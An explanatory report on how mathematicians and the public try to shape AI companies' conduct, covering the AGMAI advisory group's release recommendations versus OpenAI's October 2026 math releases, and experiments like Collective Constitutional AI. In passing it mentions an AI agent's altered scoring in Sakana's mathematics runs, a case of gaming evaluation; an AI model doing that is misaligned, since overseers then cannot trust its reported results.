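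The other common objection is that a declaration can't bind a company. The law firm McDermott agrees in *When mathematicians push back* that the declaration's force is reputational, but observes that many enforceable standards start this way. Journals could adopt the authorship rule, funders could attach conditions to grants, and mathematicians could refuse to work with companies that ignore it. This pressure works only on a company that wants something from journals, funders or mathematicians. OpenAI can publish a computer-checked proof on its own website, and the theorem would still be true if a journal refused the paper.

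Companies still seek mathematicians' goodwill, as a dispute at the California Institute of Technology showed. Students there planned a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems, with $1 million in computing credits from Anthropic and a matching pledge from OpenAI. Critics feared that it would produce a flood of poor mathematics and that the companies would take credit for the students' work. One organiser said that 2,000 mathematicians had signed a letter against the event, while 2,000 people had applied to take part or judge, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

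The letter made the organisers face their critics, and the two sides settled the dispute through negotiation. Sergei Gukov of Caltech and Terence Tao of UCLA brought the organisers together with some of the letter's signatories for talks in which both sides could propose changes. One signatory suggested looking for new proofs of old results. OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship, Anthropic and the organisers agreed to part ways, and a trading firm and a non-profit led by Tao provided support instead. Under the new format agreed in the talks, some teams would spend two months after the event revising their work with mentors.

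## The mathematicians' advisory group: outside advice on what a company releases

The Leiden Declaration conceded that its authors had no role in companies' decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI offered a few mathematicians a limited role when it sought outside advice on results its own model had found. Nine mathematicians formed an independent group, collected comments from colleagues and published recommendations. OpenAI then released results twice within four weeks, so readers can check how much of the advice it took.

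### From a protest to an advisory group

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Early in September, the company announced that the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a protest, as Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

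In the statement that Tao (2026) reproduced in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object to companies using those problems as a benchmark. Famous problems have served as landmarks because solving them usually took new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually taught to students. A solution is only a proxy for the understanding gained this way. If a company produces solutions faster than anyone can study them, more problems are solved but mathematicians' understanding may not improve.

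They also complained that companies announce results too quickly to write them up properly or cite the work the results depend on. Students lose training too, because supervisors choose problems partly for the skills students develop by working on them.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen argued that the idea of mathematical understanding has always changed with the available tools. No individual can fully absorb the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, and it may likewise take many mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof. The comparison is fair, but mathematicians built that classification over decades, so people understood its parts as it grew, whereas a model can produce a long proof without anyone understanding any of it.

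More than 7,000 people had signed the statement by 18 September, but the medallists had written it after only a week of discussion. Tao regretted that there had been no time for a consultation like the one behind the Leiden Declaration. The statement also didn't specify what steps a company should take to comply.

OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about forming its own advisory board. They declined and organised independently, with OpenAI's agreement. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, a member of the independent group, told The Harvard Crimson that they "didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI" and wanted to be able to advise any company (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026).

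The new Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) introduced itself on 21 September in *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI reported that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians. OpenAI had not yet published the solutions, and the group's first task was to advise on how to release them.

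### What independence gave the group

The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, AGMAI. Its nine members take no payment, publish their advice and offer it to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics. AGMAI says that it cannot make decisions for a company and that each company remains responsible for what it does.

This makes the arrangement a consultation, but control is divided unusually because the group could also address questions OpenAI had not asked. OpenAI asked how to release its results, and in its first recommendations the group asked labs to stop producing such results. A board appointed by OpenAI might have discussed the same idea, but the public would probably not have heard about it.

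The members' independence is limited because they depend on OpenAI for information about unreleased results and cannot share all of it. Martin Hairer, a member who works at EPFL and Imperial College London, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) that they had signed nothing restricting their public statements "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements".

Nobody elected the nine members, and Hairer acknowledges that they are not a representative sample. All of them work at well-known institutions in Europe or the United States. They disagree somewhat about the protest that led to the group. Hairer was one of the 25 original signatories, while Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, chose not to sign. The group has no students, although experts quoted in The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) say students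 have the most to lose.

### More than 600 replies

The group tried to compensate for its narrow membership with an online form open to any mathematician, which drew more than 600 replies in about a week. On 29 September it published its advice in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which describes the recommendations as "supported by a clear plurality of respondents".

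A plurality is the largest group, which may be less than half. If 40% of respondents wanted companies to release results under certain conditions, 30% wanted everything released at once and 30% wanted nothing released, conditional release would have a clear plurality even though 60% preferred something else. AGMAI's account of the survey gives no percentages, so the actual share could be well above or below half.

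The number of replies is less of a problem, since a random sample of 600 would have a margin of error of only about four percentage points. But as in the Research Data Alliance's survey, the respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical. The group also promised not to publish anyone's reply without permission. That may have encouraged frank answers, but it prevents outsiders from recounting them, which they can do with the Alliance's survey.

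It is also uncertain what the respondents supported. The form asked about one situation, in which OpenAI had announced many results without giving details, while the recommendations apply to every major lab. The group presents the request to stop as its own position, before describing the survey, so it is unclear how many respondents agreed with it.

If the group sorted the answers fairly, the plurality shows that no other approach had more support among the people who replied. That helps a company judge which kind of release would cause the least anger, but it doesn't show that most mathematicians agree with the recommendations.

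### The recommendations of 29 September

The group first asks labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. It then sets out what labs should do if they continue.

If a mathematician fully understands a result, the usual customs apply. That person should post a preprint, submit the paper to a journal and give talks about it. For results that nobody understands yet, AGMAI recommends that labs:

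1. search the literature and cite the papers that introduced each idea, even if the model found the idea independently;
2. have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements;
3. deposit the papers promptly in scholarly repositories that no lab controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes;
4. avoid using the results to market their models;
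5. publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result;
6. formalise the proofs as far as possible, so that a computer can check them, and state which ones they have not formalised;
7. explain how they chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve;
8. pay for the work of understanding the results, and let existing non-profit institutions decide who gets the money.

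The group also wants that work to remain "organic and community led", which means that a lab should pay for it without directing it.

Much of the list concerns tedious work, such as searching for earlier papers or improving a confusing proof. A model can do these jobs, so the group wants labs to finish them before publication instead of leaving them to mathematicians. The group accepts that models may not reach the standard expected of a human author, but argues that labs should still do the best they can.

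Some rough arithmetic clarifies the case for funding. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result in OpenAI's October release cost between $100 and $1,000 to compute. At that price, 372 results would cost between $37,000 and $372,000, not counting failed attempts. If one mathematician needed a month to understand and explain each result, all 372 would take 31 years.

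### What OpenAI did in October

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. One paper proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. According to The Straits Times, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that if a person had done this, "it would be an instant Fields Medal".

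OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. First, its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, and with it the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn around. The second was a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, which Moon (2026) also reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Computer scientists had widely assumed this hypothesis, which sets a minimum on how fast the time needed to solve certain logic problems grows with their size. The third concerned the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together.

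OpenAI described the new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and tried a different way of releasing them. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups of researchers to understand the results. The experts recommended three release strategies.

The table compares the recommendations with both releases.

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did by 26 October | Verdict |
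|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Continued, and defended the practice | Not followed |
| Cite the sources of ideas | Promised better citations in future releases | Partly followed |
| Write readable papers | Promised clearer exposition; a person edited one major paper | Partly followed |
| Use an independent repository | Used its own GitHub repository, with citation details and earlier versions | Partly followed |
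| Avoid marketing | Kept the announcement short, but mentioned plans to release the model | Partly followed |
| Publish prompts, reasoning, time and cost | Gave prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and estimates of computing use | Partly followed |
| Formalise proofs | Gave complete formal proofs for 42% of results on 6 October, and one for local smoothing on 26 October | Partly followed |
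| Explain the choice of problems and count the failures | Disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems | Partly followed |
| Fund understanding through non-profits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes | Partly followed |
| Let the community lead | Asked outside experts to organise groups, but chose the experts | Partly followed |

OpenAI followed some of the "partly followed" recommendations much more closely than others. It came closest to fully following the advice on formal proofs, because the group allows a lab to publish an unformalised proof if waiting would cause too much delay. Still, the company could probably have done more, since it formalised the local smoothing proof the day after its models found it, though other proofs may need definitions that nobody has yet written for a computer.

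People still have to check that the statement in a formal proof matches the original problem, because a computer can confirm only that the proof establishes that statement. The group therefore asks for a separate file containing only the statement, which an expert can read much faster than the proof. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. The company had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for difficult mathematics.

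The record on prompts is much weaker, as OpenAI published them for only ten of the 372 results (about 3%). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that, according to the company, nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, publishing all the prompts would have required little work. It would also help other researchers see how much a person had guided the model, the kind of information Agents4Science required from every entrant.

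Disclosing the number of attempts let readers calculate a success rate and compare it with the 45% OpenAI had announced earlier, which a list of successes alone would not have allowed. The October figures give 372 out of 4,000, or 9.3%. If only the fully solved problems count, the rate falls to about 234 out of 4,000, or 5.9%. The later problems may have been harder, so the model had not necessarily become worse.

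### How much the advice changed

OpenAI said in its 6 October announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it had "drawn on" the group's advice, and several details support this. Hairer had complained in September that companies were releasing major results on their own websites with very poor scholarship. Two weeks later, OpenAI published its papers with a procedure for revisions, a suggested citation for each paper and an estimate of the computing used. It also said it was looking for a community-run repository that would meet the group's guidelines.

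As with the Data Director, it is hard to know what would have happened without the group, because OpenAI published no earlier plan for the release. The company might have included formal proofs and a count of attempts anyway, since both make the results more convincing. The search for an independent repository is better evidence of the group's influence because it doesn't obviously benefit OpenAI, but it has not yet led to a change.

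The shepherds of 26 October are a more significant concession. They helped decide how OpenAI released the results, and they could form groups in their own fields, so they had a part in the work that the group wanted mathematicians to lead. But OpenAI selected them, and a non-profit institution with an open application process might have chosen people less sympathetic to the company, or from countries and universities that OpenAI doesn't know well.

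"Raw research data" is an accurate description of the manuscripts, and it discourages readers from treating them as finished papers. It could also become an excuse for not explaining them, because scientists who publish raw data are not expected to write a friendly introduction to it. The group wants labs to provide such introductions. Whether the label lowers the standard will depend on how much of the explaining OpenAI pays for.

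### The request that OpenAI refused

OpenAI continued to test its models on advanced problems. It argued that it had to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for scientists more quickly, and said it was working to release the model responsibly.

The company is right that it can't know what a model can do without testing it, and open problems make good tests because their solutions cannot be in the training data. But it doesn't need 4,000 of them to measure a model's ability, since about 400 randomly chosen problems would be enough to estimate the overall success rate to within five percentage points. A larger number is useful for comparing fields, or for solving as many problems as possible, which is what the mathematicians object to.

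The group's main concern is unequal access. Constantin quotes its warning that secret models risk "creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". A graduate student could spend three years on a problem that a company solves in an afternoon with a model the student cannot use, and releasing the solution properly would not help that student.

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports both the group's request and OpenAI's reply, and notes that the company did not accept every recommendation. In effect, OpenAI accepted advice about how to publish but not about what to study. The recommendations made this easier because they asked labs to stop but also gave detailed instructions for continuing. A company could follow those instructions without stopping and still describe itself as responsive.

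If the group had made only the first request, which it had no way to enforce, OpenAI would probably have released the same results with less information about them.

### Critics and Hairer's defence

Some mathematicians think the group should not advise companies. In a comment on Hairer's article, Jerome Buzzi wrote that AI companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had been interested "in the slightest". He thought mathematicians would do better to organise themselves and learn what the new tools can do.

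The day after the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics made a harsher criticism, aimed at OpenAI rather than the group. AHM (2026) accused the company of claiming legitimacy from the advisers while ignoring their central request. It called the publication of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

Hairer had anticipated much of this. Hairer admits that companies can ignore the advice, that they will try to use it for publicity, and that anything the group recommends will upset many mathematicians. The article gives four reasons for joining anyway:

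- Mathematicians who refuse to explain how to publish AI results properly can hardly complain when companies do it badly.
- AI has already changed mathematical research, so refusing on principle to talk to the labs would achieve nothing.
- A refusal would have let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites.
- The medallists had demanded that companies address the problem, and it would have been hypocritical to reject the first chance to discuss it with one.

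The first reason is the most convincing, and it answers part of Buzzi's objection. A mathematician on OpenAI's staff could have improved the papers, but probably would not have published standards for everyone else to judge them by. AHM itself relied on the group's request when it criticised the October release.

The fear about publicity was justified. OpenAI wrote only that it had drawn on the group's advice, but TechSpot reported that the company "said it followed" the recommendations. TechSpot also described the group as one that OpenAI had recently helped assemble. Someone who read only that article might think the advisers had approved the release. Critics of participation washing describe this risk, which can arise even when the company is honest.

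The group's best protection is publishing its advice, which lets anyone correct such an impression. It could also publish its own assessment of each major release against the list. This would take members' unpaid time and might make companies less willing to share information in advance, but it would give companies less freedom to describe their own compliance as they choose.

### What the Harvard summit asked for

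On 22 and 23 October, just before OpenAI's second release, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Most of the advice in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) is about changes universities can make without a company's permission.

Mathematicians have long given most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first. The participants want to move away from this, especially when an AI tool can produce the proof with relatively little work. They want departments to reward people who explain results, ask good questions, maintain shared databases or turn a verified machine proof into readable mathematics. A researcher who proved something independently, or made real progress on it, should still get credit even if an AI system reached the same result.

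This complements the advisory group's request for funding. Funding can pay for a workshop on 372 new results, but a young mathematician who spends a year explaining one of them also needs hiring committees to value that work. The participants ask departments to state in their hiring and promotion criteria that such contributions count. They also suggest that departments consider accepting research statements without future plans, presumably because nobody can predict which problems will still be open.

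On authorship, the summit's participants suggest that large teams list each person's role, as laboratory scientists do. If the roles are unclear, the authors should together understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for it. Neither a formal proof nor a check by another AI system would replace this duty. The participants also want mathematics to keep opportunities for people who don't use AI.

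The summit asked less of the labs, and none of its ten main recommendations was to stop testing problems on secret models. It called for lasting partnerships between universities, industry and government agencies, guided by the mathematical community and centred on students and other trainees. It also recommended that departments make it easier for people to move between universities and companies through leave, joint appointments and internships.

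The difference may reflect who attended, since people from industry helped write the Harvard recommendations but had no part in the advisory group's. Partnerships could give mathematicians earlier access to models and some influence from inside a company. They could also make critics more cautious, because a department that depends on a company for internships has a reason not to offend it. The participants want the community to guide these partnerships, but their main recommendations do not cover what the community could do if a company disagreed.

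### Wider access to models

According to Capucci (2026), who welcomed the recommendations, the advisory group also thought that labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to frontier models than by solving problems themselves.

OpenAI has since moved in this direction. On 16 November it expanded a programme that will give 200,000 researchers worldwide free access to its frontier models, according to OpenAI's *Science*. This should help mathematicians at universities that cannot afford subscriptions. The programme is for researchers in general, though, and the company's announcement doesn't link it to the group's advice.

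Free access to released models also does not address the group's central complaint, that companies attempted famous problems with models nobody else could use at the time. The two-tier system would end only if outside mathematicians could use a model before the company had worked through the list of open problems, or if the company agreed to wait.

The recommendations are not specific to OpenAI, so other labs face the same choice. For example, Alpöge's November announcement of the Riemann proof met the request for a formal version but not the request for an independent repository.

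## Collective Constitutional AI: turning public opinion into a model's rules

Almost everyone who had a say in the cases so far was a researcher, a developer or someone with a spare GPU, but people outside research have reasons to want one too. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested a way to turn the opinions of about 1,000 Americans into rules for a language model. The model was a chatbot, not a research agent, so the experiment is mainly useful as a test of the method.

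### What the public can claim

Taxpayers fund a large part of research. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Opening Up Scientific Enterprise to Public Participation*, the US government invests $170 billion a year in research and development, yet for decades communities had little access to the results. *Public Attitudes to R&D 2025* (2026), from the British science campaign group CaSE, reports a survey of 8,000 UK adults in which 66% supported more public involvement in deciding what research the country funds. Only 26% were interested in contributing to such decisions themselves, so many supporters apparently want other members of the public to do it.

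Using AI in research may make taxpayers less willing to fund it. In *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research*, a survey of 1,465 UK adults, 77% supported public funding for research in general, but only 42% did when the research involved generative AI. The drop was largest among scientifically literate, politically liberal, younger and female respondents, so a lack of scientific knowledge does not explain it.

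The Royal Society defends public engagement partly because it helps to "maintain a public mandate for science spending". That justifies listening to the public but not necessarily letting them make decisions, since people might continue to support the spending as long as they feel heard.

Language models learn from text that millions of people wrote, and medical research depends on patients' records. These writers and patients rarely have any influence over the systems that use their data.

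People who bear the risks of research have the most urgent claim to a say in it. In Flint, Michigan, where lead contaminated the drinking water, a partnership between universities and residents evaluates all research in the city and can veto it, a power that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI did not have.

### What experts can say against it

Most people cannot tell whether an experiment is well designed or whether an agent has used the right statistics. If they chose the methods, they would waste money and might harm patients. They might also choose topics badly, favouring well-known diseases over neglected ones and practical projects over basic research whose uses nobody can yet foresee.

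In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, Matias and Price (2025) discuss similar worries about letting the public help evaluate AI systems. Critics doubt that participants' judgements are reliable or objective, that the findings apply elsewhere, and that the process is practical. Matias and Price reply that people with direct experience of a system can improve an evaluation, for example by helping to decide what to measure and how to interpret the results. A patient may know that a trial measures tumour size but not the exhaustion that makes people abandon the treatment.

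Patients sometimes go beyond advising and start projects themselves. People with type 1 diabetes, frustrated by slow progress in managing the disease, founded OpenAPS, an open-source project that led to an artificial pancreas system. The Federation of American Scientists reports that more than 2,700 people have used it and that later trials showed fewer dangerous swings in blood sugar. The project shows that patients can identify a worthwhile goal that professionals have neglected, though not that an average citizen could have designed the system, since many of the founders presumably had technical skills.

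Members of the public often accept that experts should decide some questions. Smart Data Research UK (2025), a programme that gives researchers access to data from everyday digital activity, held a public dialogue about its work. Participants wanted experts to lead on technical matters such as data security, but strongly wanted to influence research priorities and the definition of public benefit. Heidari and Mohseni make a similar distinction between goals and methods.

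Expertise is therefore a good reason not to let the public vote on methods, but a much weaker reason to deny it a say in goals. Experts also have their own interests. If a funder asks only cancer researchers what to study, for example, they are likely to favor cancer research.

### How 1,000 people proposed rules

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model using a written list of principles called a constitution. The model produces pairs of answers to the same prompt, and an AI system picks the answer that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." These choices guide the training, so a different list should produce a different model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the many separate choices of paid raters.

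Anthropic staff had written the standard constitution, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) replaced it with one based on public input. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools could not balance the sample by race.

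The researchers also excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. According to a survey they cite, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023. The filter may therefore have removed many people, including some whom AI could affect even though they had never followed the news about it.

The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for large online consultations, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but could not discuss the statements with one another.

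Participants wrote most of the statements, but the organisers also influenced the agenda. People in earlier pilots had not known what to write, so the organisers supplied 21 examples to start the process, seven of them inspired by the standard constitution. They also removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity", one of the statements from the public, because a chatbot had no means of reporting anything. A research agent with an email account does, so a moderator would have to keep that statement today. Whether an agent should report illegal activity became a practical question in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which no agent reported to OpenAI.

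### How Polis measures agreement across groups

Polis looks for statements that different groups support, because choosing the most popular statements would let a large majority outvote everyone else. It places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and then divides them into clusters, which it treats as opinion groups. Here it found two groups, one almost twice the size of the other.

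For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a random member agrees with a statement:

(1 + agreements) / (2 + votes)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when a group has not voted yet. They also keep a few early votes from pushing the estimate close to 0 or 1. If three people vote and all agree, the estimate is 4/5 rather than 1.

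Suppose there is one group of 100 voters and another of 20.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree in the group of 20 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 18 | 98 of 120 (81.7%) | 0.69 |
| Second | 95 | 4 | 99 of 120 (82.5%) | 0.21 |

The first statement scores 81/102 × 19/22, or about 0.69. The second scores 96/102 × 5/22, or about 0.21. A simple count would put the second statement ahead by one vote, but the Polis measure puts it far behind because most of the smaller group rejected it.

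*Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The measure partly addresses that objection, but it protects only minorities that form a cluster. If Polis had put all 120 people in the same group, the statements would have scored 0.81 and 0.82, and the second would have won. People with a rare disease might vote like everyone else on most statements and so be scattered across the groups. Even if they all objected to one statement, its score would barely fall.

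The protection also has a drawback, because the measure favours statements that few people object to. The lowest score among the statements in the public constitution was 0.723, which means about 85% agreement in each group if there are two groups that agree equally. The first statement in the example would have scored too low. A rule about whether agents may propose experiments on animals would probably score too low as well, however it was worded, so the developer would get no guidance on a question that somebody still has to answer.

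Huang and colleagues found little polarisation. For the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. The researchers took this as a sign that people broadly agree on how chatbots should behave. The agreement may be partly because the statements were general and, as they acknowledge, people can agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it.

### From votes to training

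The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's standard constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the cutoff at 0.723. Keeping the two lists similar made the comparison fairer and reduced the risk that training would fail. But it also meant that Anthropic's existing document, rather than the votes, determined the length of the public one. A longer list would have included rules with less support.

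Two researchers separated the statements into distinct ideas, and three merged the ideas that overlapped. At each step, they worked independently and then resolved their disagreements. Finally, they rewrote every rule as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

The resulting principles all had equal weight, although participants probably cared about some more than others. The constitution also did not specify what to do when two principles conflicted, so the model had to resolve such conflicts itself. Huang and colleagues concede that these trade-offs need much more human input.

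About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in the standard one. The public version placed more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also described desirable behaviour more often than the standard constitution, which concentrated on what to avoid.

### How the public model compared with the standard one

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the other training data and the random seed. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. They rated the standard model slightly better on harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which means they would prefer it about 53% of the time.

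The public model was less biased in all nine categories of a social bias test, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question about people doesn't give enough information to answer it. The improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the constitution's emphasis on accessibility. However, all nine scores came from the same two models, so they are not nine independent tests. Training several models on each constitution with different seeds would show how much of the gap was luck, as in the autoresearch experiments.

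The models also answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On political questions, the public model declined to give an opinion more often, so its answers matched the views of every US political group slightly less well than the standard model's did. This may not matter to people who want a chatbot to be impartial rather than to share their opinions.

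The experiment did not measure whether the model followed each of its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for any model trained with Constitutional AI. The results are good evidence that a public process can produce a usable model that behaves somewhat differently, but weaker evidence that the model follows the principles the public chose.

Participants had more influence than in an ordinary consultation, because their votes largely determined the experimental model's rules. But Anthropic and its partner chose the sample, the question, the measure and the cut-off, and the vote did not oblige Anthropic to use the rules in its products.

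Applying the method to a research agent would require different rules and tests. Constitutional AI compares two answers to a prompt, but the most important decision in a research project may be which question to study, or whether to stop. Participants would need to propose rules about such decisions. Evaluators would need to watch the agent work through whole projects, or they could miss a fault like the altered scoring in Sakana's mathematics runs.

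### OpenAI asks people to judge examples

Participants in Anthropic's experiment never saw how a model would behave under the rules they endorsed. OpenAI avoided this problem in *Collective alignment* (2025) by asking members of the public to judge examples instead of writing rules. It compared their views with its Model Spec, a written account of how its models should behave.

It recruited about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The largest disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

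The 80% figure needs careful interpretation because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preferences, so the model might have agreed with people even where the Model Spec gave no clear answer. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and easier ones would probably have produced more agreement.

Turning the rankings into rules was the hardest part. In one approach, an AI model looked for disagreements, proposed changes to the Model Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated approach had missed, but a researcher could not read explanations from a million people.

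OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally against its safety policy, existing product plans and risks that individual examples don't reveal, such as mass political manipulation. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company was less likely to change a rule the more fundamental it was. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

This was a consultation, though better documented than most. OpenAI published the participants' responses and said which proposals it accepted and which it did not. Because the Model Spec already existed, readers could also compare the changes with the earlier text.

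*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI project, paired contested prompts with rubrics based on participants' values. The rubrics make people's reasons easier to inspect than rankings do, because they show what people were looking for in an answer as well as which answer they preferred. Scores based on the rubrics also predicted human rankings that the researchers had not used to create the rubrics.

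Rubrics may be the easiest part of this work to adapt to research agents, because some agents, such as Sakana's, already use them. For example, patients could contribute an item requiring a medical agent to report side effects alongside the main result. Somebody would still have to check that the agent did more than the minimum needed to satisfy the item.

### Citizens build agents from Lego

The public can also help imagine an agent before anyone builds it. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops on AI agents in general. The first two, with eight and six participants, involved members of the public such as students, priests, journalists and retirees. Participants completed short stories about an agent that had done something extraordinary or awful. They then built models of agents from materials such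 as Lego, Play-Doh and magazine cuttings, and described how each might help or harm a community.

The participants made 14 models, each with its own purpose and story. In a third workshop, 43 people from government, industry, AI research and non-governmental organisations judged how feasible the models were. They placed each model on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 and discussed the money, skills and infrastructure it would need.

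Schneiders and colleagues found it difficult to turn these ideas into working systems. A Lego model can show what someone hopes an agent will do, but a programmer also needs to know what data the agent may use, when it must ask for permission and how to tell whether it has succeeded. The researchers suggest giving each idea its own feasibility study, prototype and round of feedback. They do not report a working agent based on any of the 14 models.

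The workshop format made the translation harder. Each workshop had new participants, which brought in more viewpoints, but the people who made the models were absent when the experts assessed them. They could not explain what they had meant or reject a practical version that didn't match their intent. Schneiders and colleagues now think participants should stay involved throughout, which would require much more from volunteers than attending one afternoon workshop for a voucher.

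The workshops had a second problem that would be worse for research agents. Computer scientists first had to explain to participants what an agent is, and their explanation could easily have influenced what participants then imagined. Explaining how an agent designs an experiment would take longer and leave more room for such influence. The Data Director's working group largely avoided this problem because its members already understood the work, and its blueprint gives builders the detailed requirements that the workshops lacked.

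### Public dialogues about AI in research

A public dialogue gives a small group time to learn about a subject, question specialists and discuss it before reaching a view. It is slower than Polis but better suited to unfamiliar questions.

DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data, held a public dialogue on AI in autumn 2025. The results appear in DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue exploring views towards the development and use of AI* (2026). In three workshops in Balsall Heath, Birmingham, 22 people discussed AI systems that learn from data such as medical records inside secure research facilities. They were optimistic about the benefits to the public but worried about commercial involvement. They wanted strict privacy rules, clearer consent and training data that represented the people the AI would affect.

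Part of the discussion was about using AI to analyse data, which is part of a research agent's work. Waind, Porter and Kashef (2026), in *Let's talk AI*, report that participants wanted AI to remain a tool, not become a decision-maker. This preference resembles the Data Director's approval rule. However, 22 people from one district cannot represent the country, and the pilot was mainly meant to find out how to hold such conversations.

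The conversations kept drifting from research systems to ChatGPT, which was constantly in the news. DARE UK notes that participants were aware of this. Surveys may have the same problem without anyone noticing. Some of the 58% of respondents who do not support public funding for research that uses generative AI may be thinking of a student's essay rather than an agent that searches for drugs.

The pilot led to plans for a UK-wide deliberation in 2026, which should produce practical guidance on AI trained on sensitive data. Waind and colleagues expected interim findings in July. If the organisations that hold sensitive data, such as medical records, made following the guidance a condition of access, it could directly affect what research agents can study.

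The timing of a public dialogue also matters. Smart Data Research UK held its dialogue before commissioning its main data services, so the public's views could still affect the direction of those services. This made some of the conversations harder, because participants had to discuss services that did not exist yet.

A dialogue is most likely to change something when an institution already has a decision to make. Weeks (2026), in *Sciencewise*, describes a 2012 dialogue about a form of IVF that uses genetic material from three people to prevent mitochondrial disease. The UK's fertility regulator commissioned it and heard from more than 1,000 members of the public and almost 2,000 other stakeholders. The technique became legal in 2015 with little controversy, and in 2025 British news outlets reported the births of eight healthy babies. Weeks credits the dialogue with bringing ethical concerns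 into the open so that regulations could address them. Weeks directs the programme that supported the dialogue, so this assessment is not neutral, but the dialogue had an unusually clear route to the regulator.

No public dialogue appears to have shaped a research agent so far. Recent policy discussions have mostly involved specialists. The Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (2026) recommends policies for AI in science, drawing on 47 participants, including researchers, officials, technology companies and civil-society leaders. Civil-society groups can raise the public's concerns, but they are not a sample of the public.

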